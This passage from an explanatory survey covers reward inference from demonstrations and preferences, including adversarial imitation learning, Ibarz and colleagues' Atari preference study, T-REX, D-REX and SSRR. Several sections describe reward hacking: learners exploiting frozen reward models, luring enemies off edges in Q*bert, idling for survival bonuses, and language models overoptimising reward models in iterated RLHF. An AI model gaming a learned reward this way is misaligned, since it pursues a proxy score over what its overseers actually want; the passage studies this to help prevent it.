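where s_a is the absorbing state. In the example with two squares, the demonstrator now spends slightly more time in the absorbing state than the learner does, so reaching it early pays. Recalculating D with discounted visits makes the direct walk worth 70.0, the walk with a detour 69.0 and endless pacing about 21. With this change, the learner on the robot-arm tasks quickly learned to imitate the people. A drawback, which *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out, is that it turns a task with an end into one without, and someone has to modify the environment to add the extra state.

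Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) confirmed the effect in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. Five of their ten tasks had episodes that could end early, and in all five a longer episode usually meant better behaviour. The always-positive formula did much better than the others on these tasks when there was no absorbing state, but adding one removed the advantage. They concluded that much of the learning without the absorbing state came from the bias and not from imitation.

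The problem still affected results in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which gave learners ten demonstrations each in simplified Atari games. Fu and colleagues' formula did poorly, probably because its mostly negative rewards encouraged the learner to end the game. Forcing all episodes to the same length, a common way to remove the bias, made results in these games significantly worse, possibly because the bias had been helping. A player who survives longer in these games usually scores more.

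Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose new reward formulas, and kept those that brought the learner's behaviour closest to the demonstrations. The best was ½ · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1), where x = log D − log(1 − D). GAIL's formula rewards near-random behaviour (x around −2) about 18 per cent as much as behaviour that matches the expert, while the new formula rewards it less than 1 per cent as much. In Space Invaders, the game used for the search, the learner scored 12.5 per cent higher with the new formula than with GAIL's. Like GAIL's, the new formula is never negative, so it should also favour survival. Its lead depended on how the discriminator was trained. In tests with four methods of limiting the discriminator's overfitting and one with no limit, the new formula did better in three cases and GAIL's in two.

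### Eleven demonstrations of a door and a hammer

Orsini and colleagues also asked whether results from artificial demonstrators hold for people. Three of their tasks used a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer in a nail. Each task came with 11 trajectories. To make the tasks harder, they kept only every twentieth state-action pair, which reduces 11 recordings of 200 steps each to about 110 pairs. Both a trained program and a human operator had demonstrated all three tasks, but the human pen data consisted of one very long recording, so the comparison covered only the door and hammer tasks.

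Pauses in human demonstrations can mislead a discriminator. Suppose an operator stops near the door handle to think, so that staying still makes up 97 per cent of the recorded actions there. The decision to move depends on how long the operator has been thinking, which the recorded state does not include. A learner that matches the recording will therefore stay still with 97 per cent probability at every step there, and about one time in six it will wait for more than 60 of its 200 steps.

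The learner always had exactly 200 steps, but the operator could end a recording whenever the task seemed finished, and some recordings ran longer than that. The learner might therefore have to make the same movement faster or slower than the operator did, and the discriminator would then classify its actions as unlike the operator's even if the hand followed the same path.

Operators also sometimes stopped just before the door was fully open, even though the task's official score is highest when it is fully open. A learner that copied them perfectly would miss some of that score. It would also have to continue past the point where the operator stopped, into situations that appear in no recording. Some of the hammer demonstrations had low scores, and Orsini and colleagues suspect these were failed attempts.

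They trained agents with many combinations of more than 50 design choices, and the best choices depended on who had given the demonstrations.

| Design choice | Program's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| What the discriminator sees | States and actions | States only |
| Restraint on the discriminator | Less important | More important |
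| Discriminator network | Size matters little | Smaller and slower-learning is better |

The first two rows are outright reversals. Hiding the actions probably helps because the operator and the learner move at different speeds. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the choice of formula matters because some formulas punish mismatches more heavily than others. For example, if the hand is still holding the door after the operator would have stopped, it is in a situation that no person recorded, and D might be 0.001. The reward there is about 0 under −log(1 − D), but about −6.9 at every step under log D − log(1 − D), and that penalty grows without limit as the discriminator becomes more certain. When an exact match is impossible, a learner under such a penalty may give up useful behaviour to avoid a few unfamiliar situations.

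The last two rows suggest that a discriminator memorises one person's habits more easily than a program's. The method that best countered this on the human data assumes that some of the learner's behaviour is already as good as the demonstrator's, so the discriminator does not have to reject all of it.

Orsini and colleagues caution that it is hard to draw general conclusions from two tasks. Both use the same simulated hand, and the time limit that caused some of the trouble is peculiar to the setup. Still, the two tasks show that a ranking of methods based on demonstrations by programs does not always hold for demonstrations by people.

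The count of 11 runs also leaves out the information used to choose settings. The results are roughly what someone could expect from the best of 13 random combinations of settings, judged by the task's true score. Someone who infers a reward because they can't write one down doesn't have that score to choose with.

### Can generated demonstrations replace human ones?

Another way to make up for having few recordings is to generate more. *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data. The same model serves as the discriminator, because it is better at removing noise from state-action pairs that resemble the demonstrator's. In each round it generates new pairs, and the learner keeps those with a higher discriminator output, D, than the average real pair. The discriminator then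 trains on seven generated pairs for every real one.

With a single real trajectory of 1,000 pairs, the best scores exceeded the demonstrator's in three simulated-robot tasks. HalfCheetah, a running robot, scored 5,885 against the demonstrator's 4,663. The learned reward also followed the true one more closely than in an earlier diffusion method without generated pairs, and for the hopping robot the correlation rose from 77 to 90 per cent. These runs used the always-positive reward formula, which may have helped the robots that can fall. A reward for surviving longer cannot explain the HalfCheetah result, because HalfCheetah's episodes don't end early.

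The generated pairs accounted for only part of the improvement. Li and colleagues also replayed more often the demonstrated pairs that the discriminator was worst at recognising. On a walking robot, that step alone reached 4,907 and the generated pairs alone 4,557, while the two together reached 5,743. The generator learned from just one demonstration, so it could fill in the gaps between recorded pairs but could not supply a strategy that the demonstration lacked. Li and colleagues call their demonstrators human, but they used standard benchmark recordings, which normally come from trained programs.

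In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) built an automated teacher for a simulated robot arm and compared its demonstrations directly with human ones. The teacher reads the exact position of every object from the simulator and follows a scripted series of movements, which a language model revises after a failure. They trained a policy to copy 50 successful recordings of the teacher per task, and trained the same policy on 50 human demonstrations per task with the same training budget. The policy succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time when it copied the teacher and 97.7 per cent when it copied people.

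The teacher's movements were jerkier than people's. On one group of tasks, it pushed a control close to its limit in 16 per cent of frames, compared with 3 per cent for people. Kingetsu and colleagues slowed the teacher down and recorded everything again. This removed the difference, but success rose only from 55.3 to 60.2 per cent, compared with 97.8 per cent with human demonstrations. Their measurements did not capture what else made the human recordings better to copy.

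The policy trained on the teacher's recordings caught up, reaching 96.0 per cent, once it could practise with a reward for each success. Generated demonstrations were very useful for getting this practice started. On a harder set of 57 tasks, an existing policy never succeeded at 27. Practice alone produced successes on 10 of those 27, while practice after copying the teacher produced successes on all of them. But the reward came from a checker built into the simulator rather than from inference, and reward inference is meant for tasks that have no such checker.

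A discriminator trained on the automated teacher's recordings could learn to treat jerky movements as a mark of expertise, because they distinguish the teacher from people almost perfectly. It could then reward the learner for pushing its controls to the limit.

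## Human Atari play combined with preferences

A discriminator that misclassifies jerky movements as expert play will keep rewarding them, because nobody checks what the learner does with the reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added this check. An expert game tester first recorded demonstrations, then an annotator watched pairs of short clips of the learner's own play and marked the better clip in each pair. These preference labels provided most of the information about the reward. The demonstrations mainly helped the learner reach parts of the game where its clips were worth comparing.

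The experiments covered nine games, with three to nine recorded episodes of each and up to 6,800 preference labels. At 15 decisions a second, the recordings last from about 12 minutes for Private Eye to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. At 750 labels an hour, the full set of labels takes nine hours, or about 87 per cent of the human time in Q\*bert and 98 per cent in Private Eye, not counting the practice needed to play so well.

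### From comparisons to a reward

Each clip lasts 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. The annotator picks the better clip, calls the pair a tie, or discards it as impossible to compare. A network called the reward model looks at the last four screens and outputs a reward. To train it on the labels, one needs a formula that connects rewards with choices. Ibarz and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players:

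P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. This is the Boltzmann-rational formula for two options with β = 1. Training adjusts the network to make the annotator's actual choices as probable as possible. Ibarz and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, so no choice has a probability below 5 per cent. This limits how far a single mistaken label can distort the reward.

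A comparison shows which of two clips is better but not by how much. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference between these two cases only if its training data also includes comparisons with clips of intermediate value.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not affect the formula, because both clips have the same length. In the methods of the previous section, such a constant could make the learner prolong an episode or cut it short. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this by hiding the ends of episodes from the learner, so that it played one continuous game. This caused a different problem in Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface regularly. Losing the game now brought only a small penalty, which the learner offset by staying underwater and shooting more enemies, so it never learned to surface.

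### Two uses for the recordings

The first use of the recordings is to train the policy. Before playing the game itself, the learner is trained to copy the tester. It estimates the value of each action and is penalized unless its estimate for the tester's action exceeds that for every other action by a fixed margin. The penalty applies throughout training, and the recordings stay in the memory the learner trains on.

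The learner then plays for a while, and the annotator labels 500 pairs of clips from this early play. The reward model trains on these labels, and the learner goes through the recordings again, now with predicted rewards attached. Training then continues for 500 rounds. In each round, the learner practises for 100,000 steps, the annotator labels some randomly chosen pairs, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. The rounds total 50 million steps, or 39 days of continuous play, and the annotator sees less than 1 per cent of it.

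In some runs, the recordings also helped train the reward model. A program paired each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 pairs with a random clip of the tester's play and marked the tester's clip as better. These automatic labels train the reward model to distinguish the tester's play from the learner's, much as a discriminator does, but they cover only the learner's early play. They require no human time and make up about an eighth of the 7,800 labels. In runs without them, the recordings influence the reward only indirectly, by changing what the learner does and therefore what the annotator sees.

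In most runs, the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points. This let Ibarz and colleagues run many experiments, but it removed human error from them.

### How little play was enough

The table gives average scores with 6,800 labels from this program. The last column is for runs that used the recordings in both ways.

| Game | Recorded play | Tester's score | Labels alone | Labels and recordings |
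|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 84 min | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 64 min | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Enduro | 47 min | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Beamrider | 43 min | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Hero | 37 min | 71,023 | – | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 min | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | 20 min | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 12 min | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Breakout | 12 min | 38 | 100 | 85 |

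The human demonstrations were indispensable in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare. A learner that starts with random moves almost never scores in these games, so nearly every pair consists of two clips without points, and the annotator can only call it a tie. More labels do not help until the learner produces clips that the annotator can rank.

A fifth of the recorded human play, typically a single episode, was enough to improve scores significantly in Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Q\*bert. That is about two and a half minutes of play in Private Eye or four minutes in Montezuma's Revenge. Half the recordings worked about as well as all of them.

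Recordings also saved labelling time. In Q\*bert, the learner did better with the recordings and about 1,100 labels (under three hours of human time) than with 6,800 labels alone (nine hours). Ibarz and colleagues estimate that, across the games, recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Recordings alone were not enough either, since adding labels beat pure copying in every game except Private Eye. In that game, adding labels made the learner much worse than a pure copier unless the automatic labels were included. With them, it scored 52,000, compared with 42,500 for the same kind of learner trained on the game's real score.

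The results were less encouraging when people did the labelling. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In most games the learner did about as well as with the program's labels, and in Beamrider it did better, but in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge it did clearly worse. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference so well that the learner could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball for an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors marked down clips in which the player died, which the game's score does not do, and the learner became passive. Between 5 and 10 per cent of their labels were also mistakes. Tests with artificial errors suggest that this matters little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.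 So the evidence that a few minutes of play are enough to make progress in that game depends on labels that match the score without error.

### When the expert is a poor guide

The tester played some games badly, and this affected the learner in different ways. Strong Breakout players tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball destroys many bricks from behind, but the tester never did this. Automatic labels lowered the learner's score in this game, and Ibarz and colleagues blame the quality of the play. It isn't obvious how the play caused this, since the early clips compared with the tester's came from a learner that had just been copying the tester, and they can't have shown much tunnelling either. Breakout scores also varied widely between runs, depending on whether the learner happened to discover tunnelling, and there were only three runs per setting.

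The evidence is clearer in Enduro, a racing game where Tucker and colleagues' learner had scored only a few points from recordings alone. With preference labels alone, Ibarz and colleagues' learner scored 1,600, two and a half times the tester's average. Adding the recordings lowered its score to 1,200, and extra labels then no longer improved it. The likely reason is the margin penalty, which keeps pulling the learner towards the tester's choices long after it plays better than the tester.

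Phasing out the penalty during training raised the score in Enduro but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learner still needed the tester's guidance. The right setting therefore depends on whether the learner will end up better than the demonstrator. Researchers can easily check this if they have a score. Otherwise, they could ask the annotator late in training to compare the tester's clips with the learner's, and drop the penalty once the annotator starts to prefer the learner's.

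Poor play in the demonstrations isn't always harmful. The tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points, but the learner won by 19 whether or not it had the tester's recordings.

### What happens when the labels stop

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model could train a new learner without any further labels. They took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new learner on it from scratch. The new learner did not do significantly better in any game than learners whose reward model had kept changing during training. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward kept rising while its real score collapsed.

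This is reward hacking, in which the learner finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly but the annotator would not have wanted. The reward model had learned from clips of one learner's play, so its predictions were reliable mainly in similar situations. A new learner explores differently and may reach a situation that the model wrongly rates highly. Reinforcement learning then trains it to keep returning there.

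Errors in timing are one source of such loopholes. Over 1,000 steps, the predicted rewards matched the real ones fairly well in most games, but over 25 steps the match was looser. If the model gives its reward just before the player picks up a key instead of when the player picks it up, the total over a whole game is still about right. But a learner could step towards the key and back forever, collecting the reward each time without picking anything up.

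Continued labelling closed these loopholes. Once the learner used a trick often enough for it to appear in the random clips, the annotator marked those clips down, and the next update lowered the predicted reward. Even with continued labelling, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the real score drop while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors. These drops were temporary, and they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

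This protection is weaker against rare tricks. The labelling rate fell during training from roughly 50 pairs per round to about five, or ten clips from 100,000 steps. Those clips will probably include a trick that takes up a tenth of the learner's play, but a trick that takes up a thousandth would appear in them only about once in a hundred rounds. Missing it would have little effect on a game score but could do serious harm if the trick were dangerous.

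*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran a similar test on language models. In each of four rounds, a model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a much larger model judged them in place of humans, and a new reward model trained on the labels. After one round, heavy training against the reward model drove the true score below zero. Further rounds narrowed the gap between predicted and true reward, especially when the reward model trained on labels from all rounds. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was also important, because a policy that had already exploited an earlier reward model often failed to recover with further training, even though the reward had improved.

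### Forty-five hours of amateur play

Few projects have an expert game tester, but it is easy to collect recordings from the public. For *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017), Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues put five Atari games on a website and recorded whoever played them. They collected 2,367 episodes, about 45 hours of play, from people of very mixed ability. They trained a learner to copy either all the episodes of a game or only those with the highest scores. The table covers three of the games. Its third row comes from earlier work by Hester and colleagues, who used recordings of the same tester that Ibarz and colleagues used.

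| What the learner copied | Q\*bert | Ms. Pac-Man | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All amateur episodes | 146 | 250 | 7 |
| Best 5 per cent of episodes | 545 | 418 | 36 |
| Expert tester's episodes | 5,134 | 692 | 576 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 162 | 211 | 0 |

In Q\*bert, seven hours of amateur play taught the learner nothing useful, while 84 minutes of the tester's play led to a score of over 5,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best of 668 amateur episodes scored lower than the tester's worst. Kurin and colleagues conclude that recording skilled players is more important than recording a lot of play.

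The comparison with the tester isn't entirely fair, because the two teams' learners differed in other ways. For example, Kurin and colleagues' learner chose an action every frame instead of every fourth. The first two rows are better evidence, since only the selection of episodes changed. Training on the selected twentieth of the episodes did better than training on the whole collection in all three games. In the other two games, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, no selection did better than random moves. The learner also had access to the games' real points, so these results are about copying, not inferring a reward. Selecting the best episodes requires a score, or someone who can rank the recordings.

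### Dividing a person's time

In the time it takes to record an episode of Q\*bert, an annotator can label about 210 pairs of clips. Which is the better use of that time depends partly on what the learner already knows. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a learner that chooses its own questions, collecting demonstrations before asking them is at least as good as the reverse order. This is because the learner can choose more informative questions once it has seen some demonstrations, while a demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it. In simulations, the advantage of collecting demonstrations first was small but consistent.

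In three simulated tasks, one demonstration and ten questions taught the learner as much as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration. Further demonstrations helped less reliably. With a robot arm, for which good demonstrations are hard to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because they made the learner more confident in a wrong estimate.

Bıyık and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. People found the robot trained with questions better at the task. Many had trouble steering the arm, and the reward inferred from five demonstrations often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. When the researchers moved the obstacle closer, some of these robots did not try to reach the goal. But people did not find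 answering questions easier than demonstrating, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

In the same work, the learner assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stops when no remaining question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. The expected information also depends on whether a person can answer. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour would split the possibilities neatly, but the answer would be nearly random, so the learner would expect little information from it.

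Which kind of feedback is most informative also depends on how much of it is available. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how far each kind narrows down the possible rewards in a small grid. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them most, because a demonstration ranks one route above every alternative, while a comparison involves only two routes. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most.

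In the six-square grid, for example, perfect demonstrations can establish only that the penalty for a grey square is at least three times the penalty for a white one. But a person can compare two routes that nobody would choose. If they prefer pacing over nine white squares to crossing the grey one, but prefer crossing the grey one to pacing over eleven white squares, the grey penalty must be between 9 and 11 times the white penalty. A learner will need this narrower range to choose between a grey square and a longer detour in another grid.

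Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found a similar pattern in over 1,000 training runs with language models, where the demonstrations were written answers. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger totals, it was better for most of the examples to be preferences. On three of four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. But preferences alone worked poorly in mathematics, because the untrained model rarely wrote out its reasoning. Training on demonstrations first, using less than a tenth of the budget, raised performance in mathematics by 15 to 20 per cent. Similarly, in Montezuma's Revenge, labels were useless until the learner had learned enough from recordings to produce behaviour worth comparing. The language models were trained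 directly on the preferences without a separate reward model, so the exact proportions may not carry over to reward inference.

No single split between demonstrations and preferences works everywhere. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, extended automatic labelling by ranking demonstrations above everything the learner does throughout training, not just above its early play. With simulated feedback, this beat the usual sequence of demonstrations followed by preferences in all four tasks. But when they varied the mix, demonstrations alone did best in two tasks, and an even split did best in a third, though by a margin within the statistical noise. Their demonstrators' performance was close to the best achievable. With a weaker demonstrator, like the Enduro tester, the ranking would become false as soon as the learner overtook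 the demonstrator, and the reward model would keep training on that false ranking.

A learner can also use the questions to make up for what the demonstrations left out. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to people. An ordinary learner would infer that closeness to people doesn't matter, and would use its first questions to correct that mistake. The paper's learner first works out which features the person controlled carefully. It keeps its estimates for those features, discards the others, and asks about routes that differ in the neglected features. It also tells the person which features to look at. In simulations that started from ten demonstrations, discarding the unreliable estimates improved results by up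 to 30.8 per cent when questions were few. In a study with real users, discarding these estimates and telling people which features to look at each helped, and doing both helped more.

The method relies on a language model to label features as irrelevant to the task, and the learner assumes that those features have weights close to zero. If the language model mislabels a relevant feature, the explanations direct the person's attention away from it, and the learner treats the person's answers as containing no information about it.

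## Learning from ranked poor players

Ibarz and colleagues' learner needed an annotator throughout training, and in Enduro the tester's mediocre play held it back. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried to avoid both problems by ranking demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, infers a reward from 12 recordings of poor play, sorted from worst to best. Sorting them takes at most 66 comparisons, and no one has to judge anything after that. In seven of eight Atari games, the learner scored higher than the best recording.

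### Why poor play misleads an ordinary learner

Most IRL methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour. If a player keeps bumping into obstacles, that reward has to make bumping worthwhile, or at least harmless. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for occasional mistakes, but it treats a mistake the player makes most of the time as a preference.

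In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary Bayesian IRL with Bayesian REX, a Bayesian version of T-REX, on 100 random 6-by-6 grids with four features. The poor demonstrations were random walks. The table shows how much value the learned policy lost.

| Number of demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
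| Optimal walks, ordinary Bayesian IRL | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Random walks, ordinary Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Ranked random walks, Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The ordinary method learned little more from thirty random walks than from two. With a ranking, ten or more random walks were about as informative as the same number of optimal demonstrations. The test favored Bayesian REX, the method that used the ranking, because the ordinary method assumed a nearly flawless demonstrator (β = 50). The ranking also came from the true reward, so it contained no errors.

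### An example with three runs

Suppose a player in a simple game collects coins and bumps into obstacles, and someone ranks three of the player's runs.

| Run | Coins | Bumps | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 200 |
| Best | 11 | 1 | 300 |

A method that matches feature averages would aim for 8 coins and 2 bumps. T-REX instead fits a reward whose totals rank the runs in the right order. For example, 1 point per coin and −1 per bump gives totals of 2, 6 and 10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge picks the better of two runs 4 points apart 98 per cent of the time. The same reward gives 20 points to a run with 20 coins and no bumps, twice the total of the best recording. Reinforcement learning can then search for such a run even though nobody has demonstrated one, which is called extrapolating beyond the demonstrator.

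Three runs are too few to determine the reward. A reward of 2 points per coin and 2 per bump gives totals of 16, 20 and 24, with the same gaps, so it fits equally well. The ranking cannot distinguish the two rewards because the runs with more coins always had fewer bumps. A fourth run with 8 coins and no bumps, ranked above the middle run, would rule out rewarding bumps.

In the Atari games, a neural network like Ibarz and colleagues' reward model replaces the coins and bumps. To get enough training data from 12 runs, Brown and colleagues cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from them and labelled the clip from the better run as better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor run can contain a good moment. They never let the clip from the better run start earlier in the game than the other clip, which encouraged the network to reward progress. They also hid the score and the number of lives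 so that the network could not read them off the screen. They then froze the reward, and the learner practised for 50 million frames.

### Scores against the best recording

For demonstrations, Brown and colleagues used a program whose training they had stopped early, and they ranked its runs by the true score. The table gives the best result from three training attempts.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX |
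|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

GAIL, the adversarial method, learned from ten runs by the version of the program that had produced the best recording. GAIL beat the average recording only in Space Invaders.

The largest gain, in Q\*bert, is weak evidence that T-REX inferred the goal. The learned reward matched the true score poorly there, and the learner had found that it could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games with no clear winner. In Hero, a maze game, the learner never scored.

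In tests on simulated robots, the learner tended to get better at the style of behaviour it had seen. When the best recording of a running robot covered a distance of 12.5, the learner reached 46.9 with a similar but faster crawling gait. When the best recording covered 89.9, it reached 143.4, compared with 199 from training on the true reward. For a four-legged robot, the inferred reward extrapolated badly, and the learner covered only 7.3 when the best recording had covered 54.6.

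### Unreliable rankings and human players

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of ranking errors by swapping neighbouring runs in the ranking for a hopping robot. T-REX performed well until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order.

Paid online workers also compared videos of the Atari runs, with six judgements per pair. The majority judgement was right between 59 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game, yet the learner beat the best recording in five of the eight games. Overall accuracy did not predict the learner's success very well. In Beam Rider, where the majority was right 63 per cent of the time, the learner did as well as with a perfect ranking, but in Enduro, where the figure was 59 per cent, it scored almost nothing.

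The order in which runs were recorded may also serve as a ranking. When the runs came from a program that was still learning, ranking them by date worked about as well as ranking them by true reward on most of the robot tasks. People tend to improve with practice too, so the same approach might work for them.

The tests on human play used 12 amateur recordings per game, ranked by score, from Kurin and colleagues' collection. T-REX beat the best amateur score in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). Copying the best amateur episodes worked far less well in all three. But T-REX fell short of the best amateur score in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms. Pac-Man (551 against 1,360), which, like Hero, combine a maze with several competing aims.

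### Making a ranking out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a person to rank anything. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then makes the copy worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the Atari games, the share of random actions was 2, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, with 20 runs at each level. D-REX ranks these 100 runs from least to most random and passes them to T-REX. Things probably matter to the demonstrator if they become rarer as the share of random actions rises, like the coins in the example above, and probably don't if they are equally common at every level.

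The method assumes only that the demonstrator plays better than chance and that more noise makes the play worse. With ten unranked recordings per Atari game and one recording for each of two robots, the learner beat the best recording in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it lost by 9.5 points on average, although the demonstrator had won by 3.7.

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator:

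V\* − V_demonstrator > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here V\* is the value of the best policy, e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d is the distance between the learned policy's feature totals and those of the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the last term is 2, so the guarantee applies only if the demonstrator's value is more than 2 below V\*. It therefore does not cover demonstrators who are close to the best policy.

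### How much worse does noise make the play?

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) proved that with three runs, its training formula pushes the middle run's total reward to exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 per cent therefore lead to the same rewards as 0, 50 and 100 per cent. A run with 1 per cent noise is usually almost as good as a clean one, but the learned reward would place it halfway between the clean run and the run with 100 per cent noise.

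When Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained programs in ten tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness varied between tasks. Their method, SSRR, estimates this curve. It first uses Fu and colleagues' adversarial method to get a rough reward and a policy. SSRR then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward so that each run's total reward matches the height of the curve at that run's noise level. Chen and colleagues also added noise while training the rough reward, because otherwise that reward would be unreliable for noisy play.

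| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

SSRR's rewards had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. The curve explains only part of this difference. When Chen and colleagues gave D-REX the same noisy runs as SSRR, its correlation in Hopper rose from −0.02 to 0.88, so most of the gain there came from better runs. In Ant, D-REX's correlation fell to 0.20 while SSRR's reached 0.97, so the curve was essential there. For both methods, they trained policies on whichever of five learned rewards best matched the true one, a choice that requires knowing the true reward.

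They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre human demonstrations. The robot's successful returns were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations and had more spin. It succeeded on 75 per cent of its strokes, compared with 20 per cent for the adversarial method alone.

Random noise is a crude way to imitate bad play. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, note that the damage depends on whether the noise hits a critical moment, and that noise produces only some kinds of poor play. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that more noise may not always mean worse play in complex tasks. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for optimising a fixed reward, which carries the risk that Ibarz and colleagues found with frozen reward models.

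### Rewards that pay for survival

In the example with three runs, the best run was also the longest. A reward of 0.04 per step, with nothing for coins or bumps, gives totals of 4, 8 and 12, so it fits the ranking just as well as the sensible reward. Under this reward, a learner that stood still for 1,000 steps would earn 40, more than three times as much as the best run.

D-REX had this problem. Its reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and some learners sat at the start screen to collect it. Brown and colleagues added four 500-step recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. In the example, standing still for 500 steps earns 20 under the survival reward, so ranking it last rules that reward out. This fix requires someone to know that doing nothing is bad, and it would be harmful in a task where doing nothing is the safest option.

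Brown and colleagues trained another learner with a reward of 1 for every step and no information from the recordings, to check how much of D-REX's success came from survival.

| Game | Best recording | D-REX | 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
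| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

An agent rewarded only for surviving beat the best recorded demonstration in three of the seven games, so D-REX's success in those three proves little. Enduro and Seaquest are more informative, because a player can survive indefinitely in either game by doing nothing, and D-REX still learned to play.

### Testing a reward with a player who does nothing

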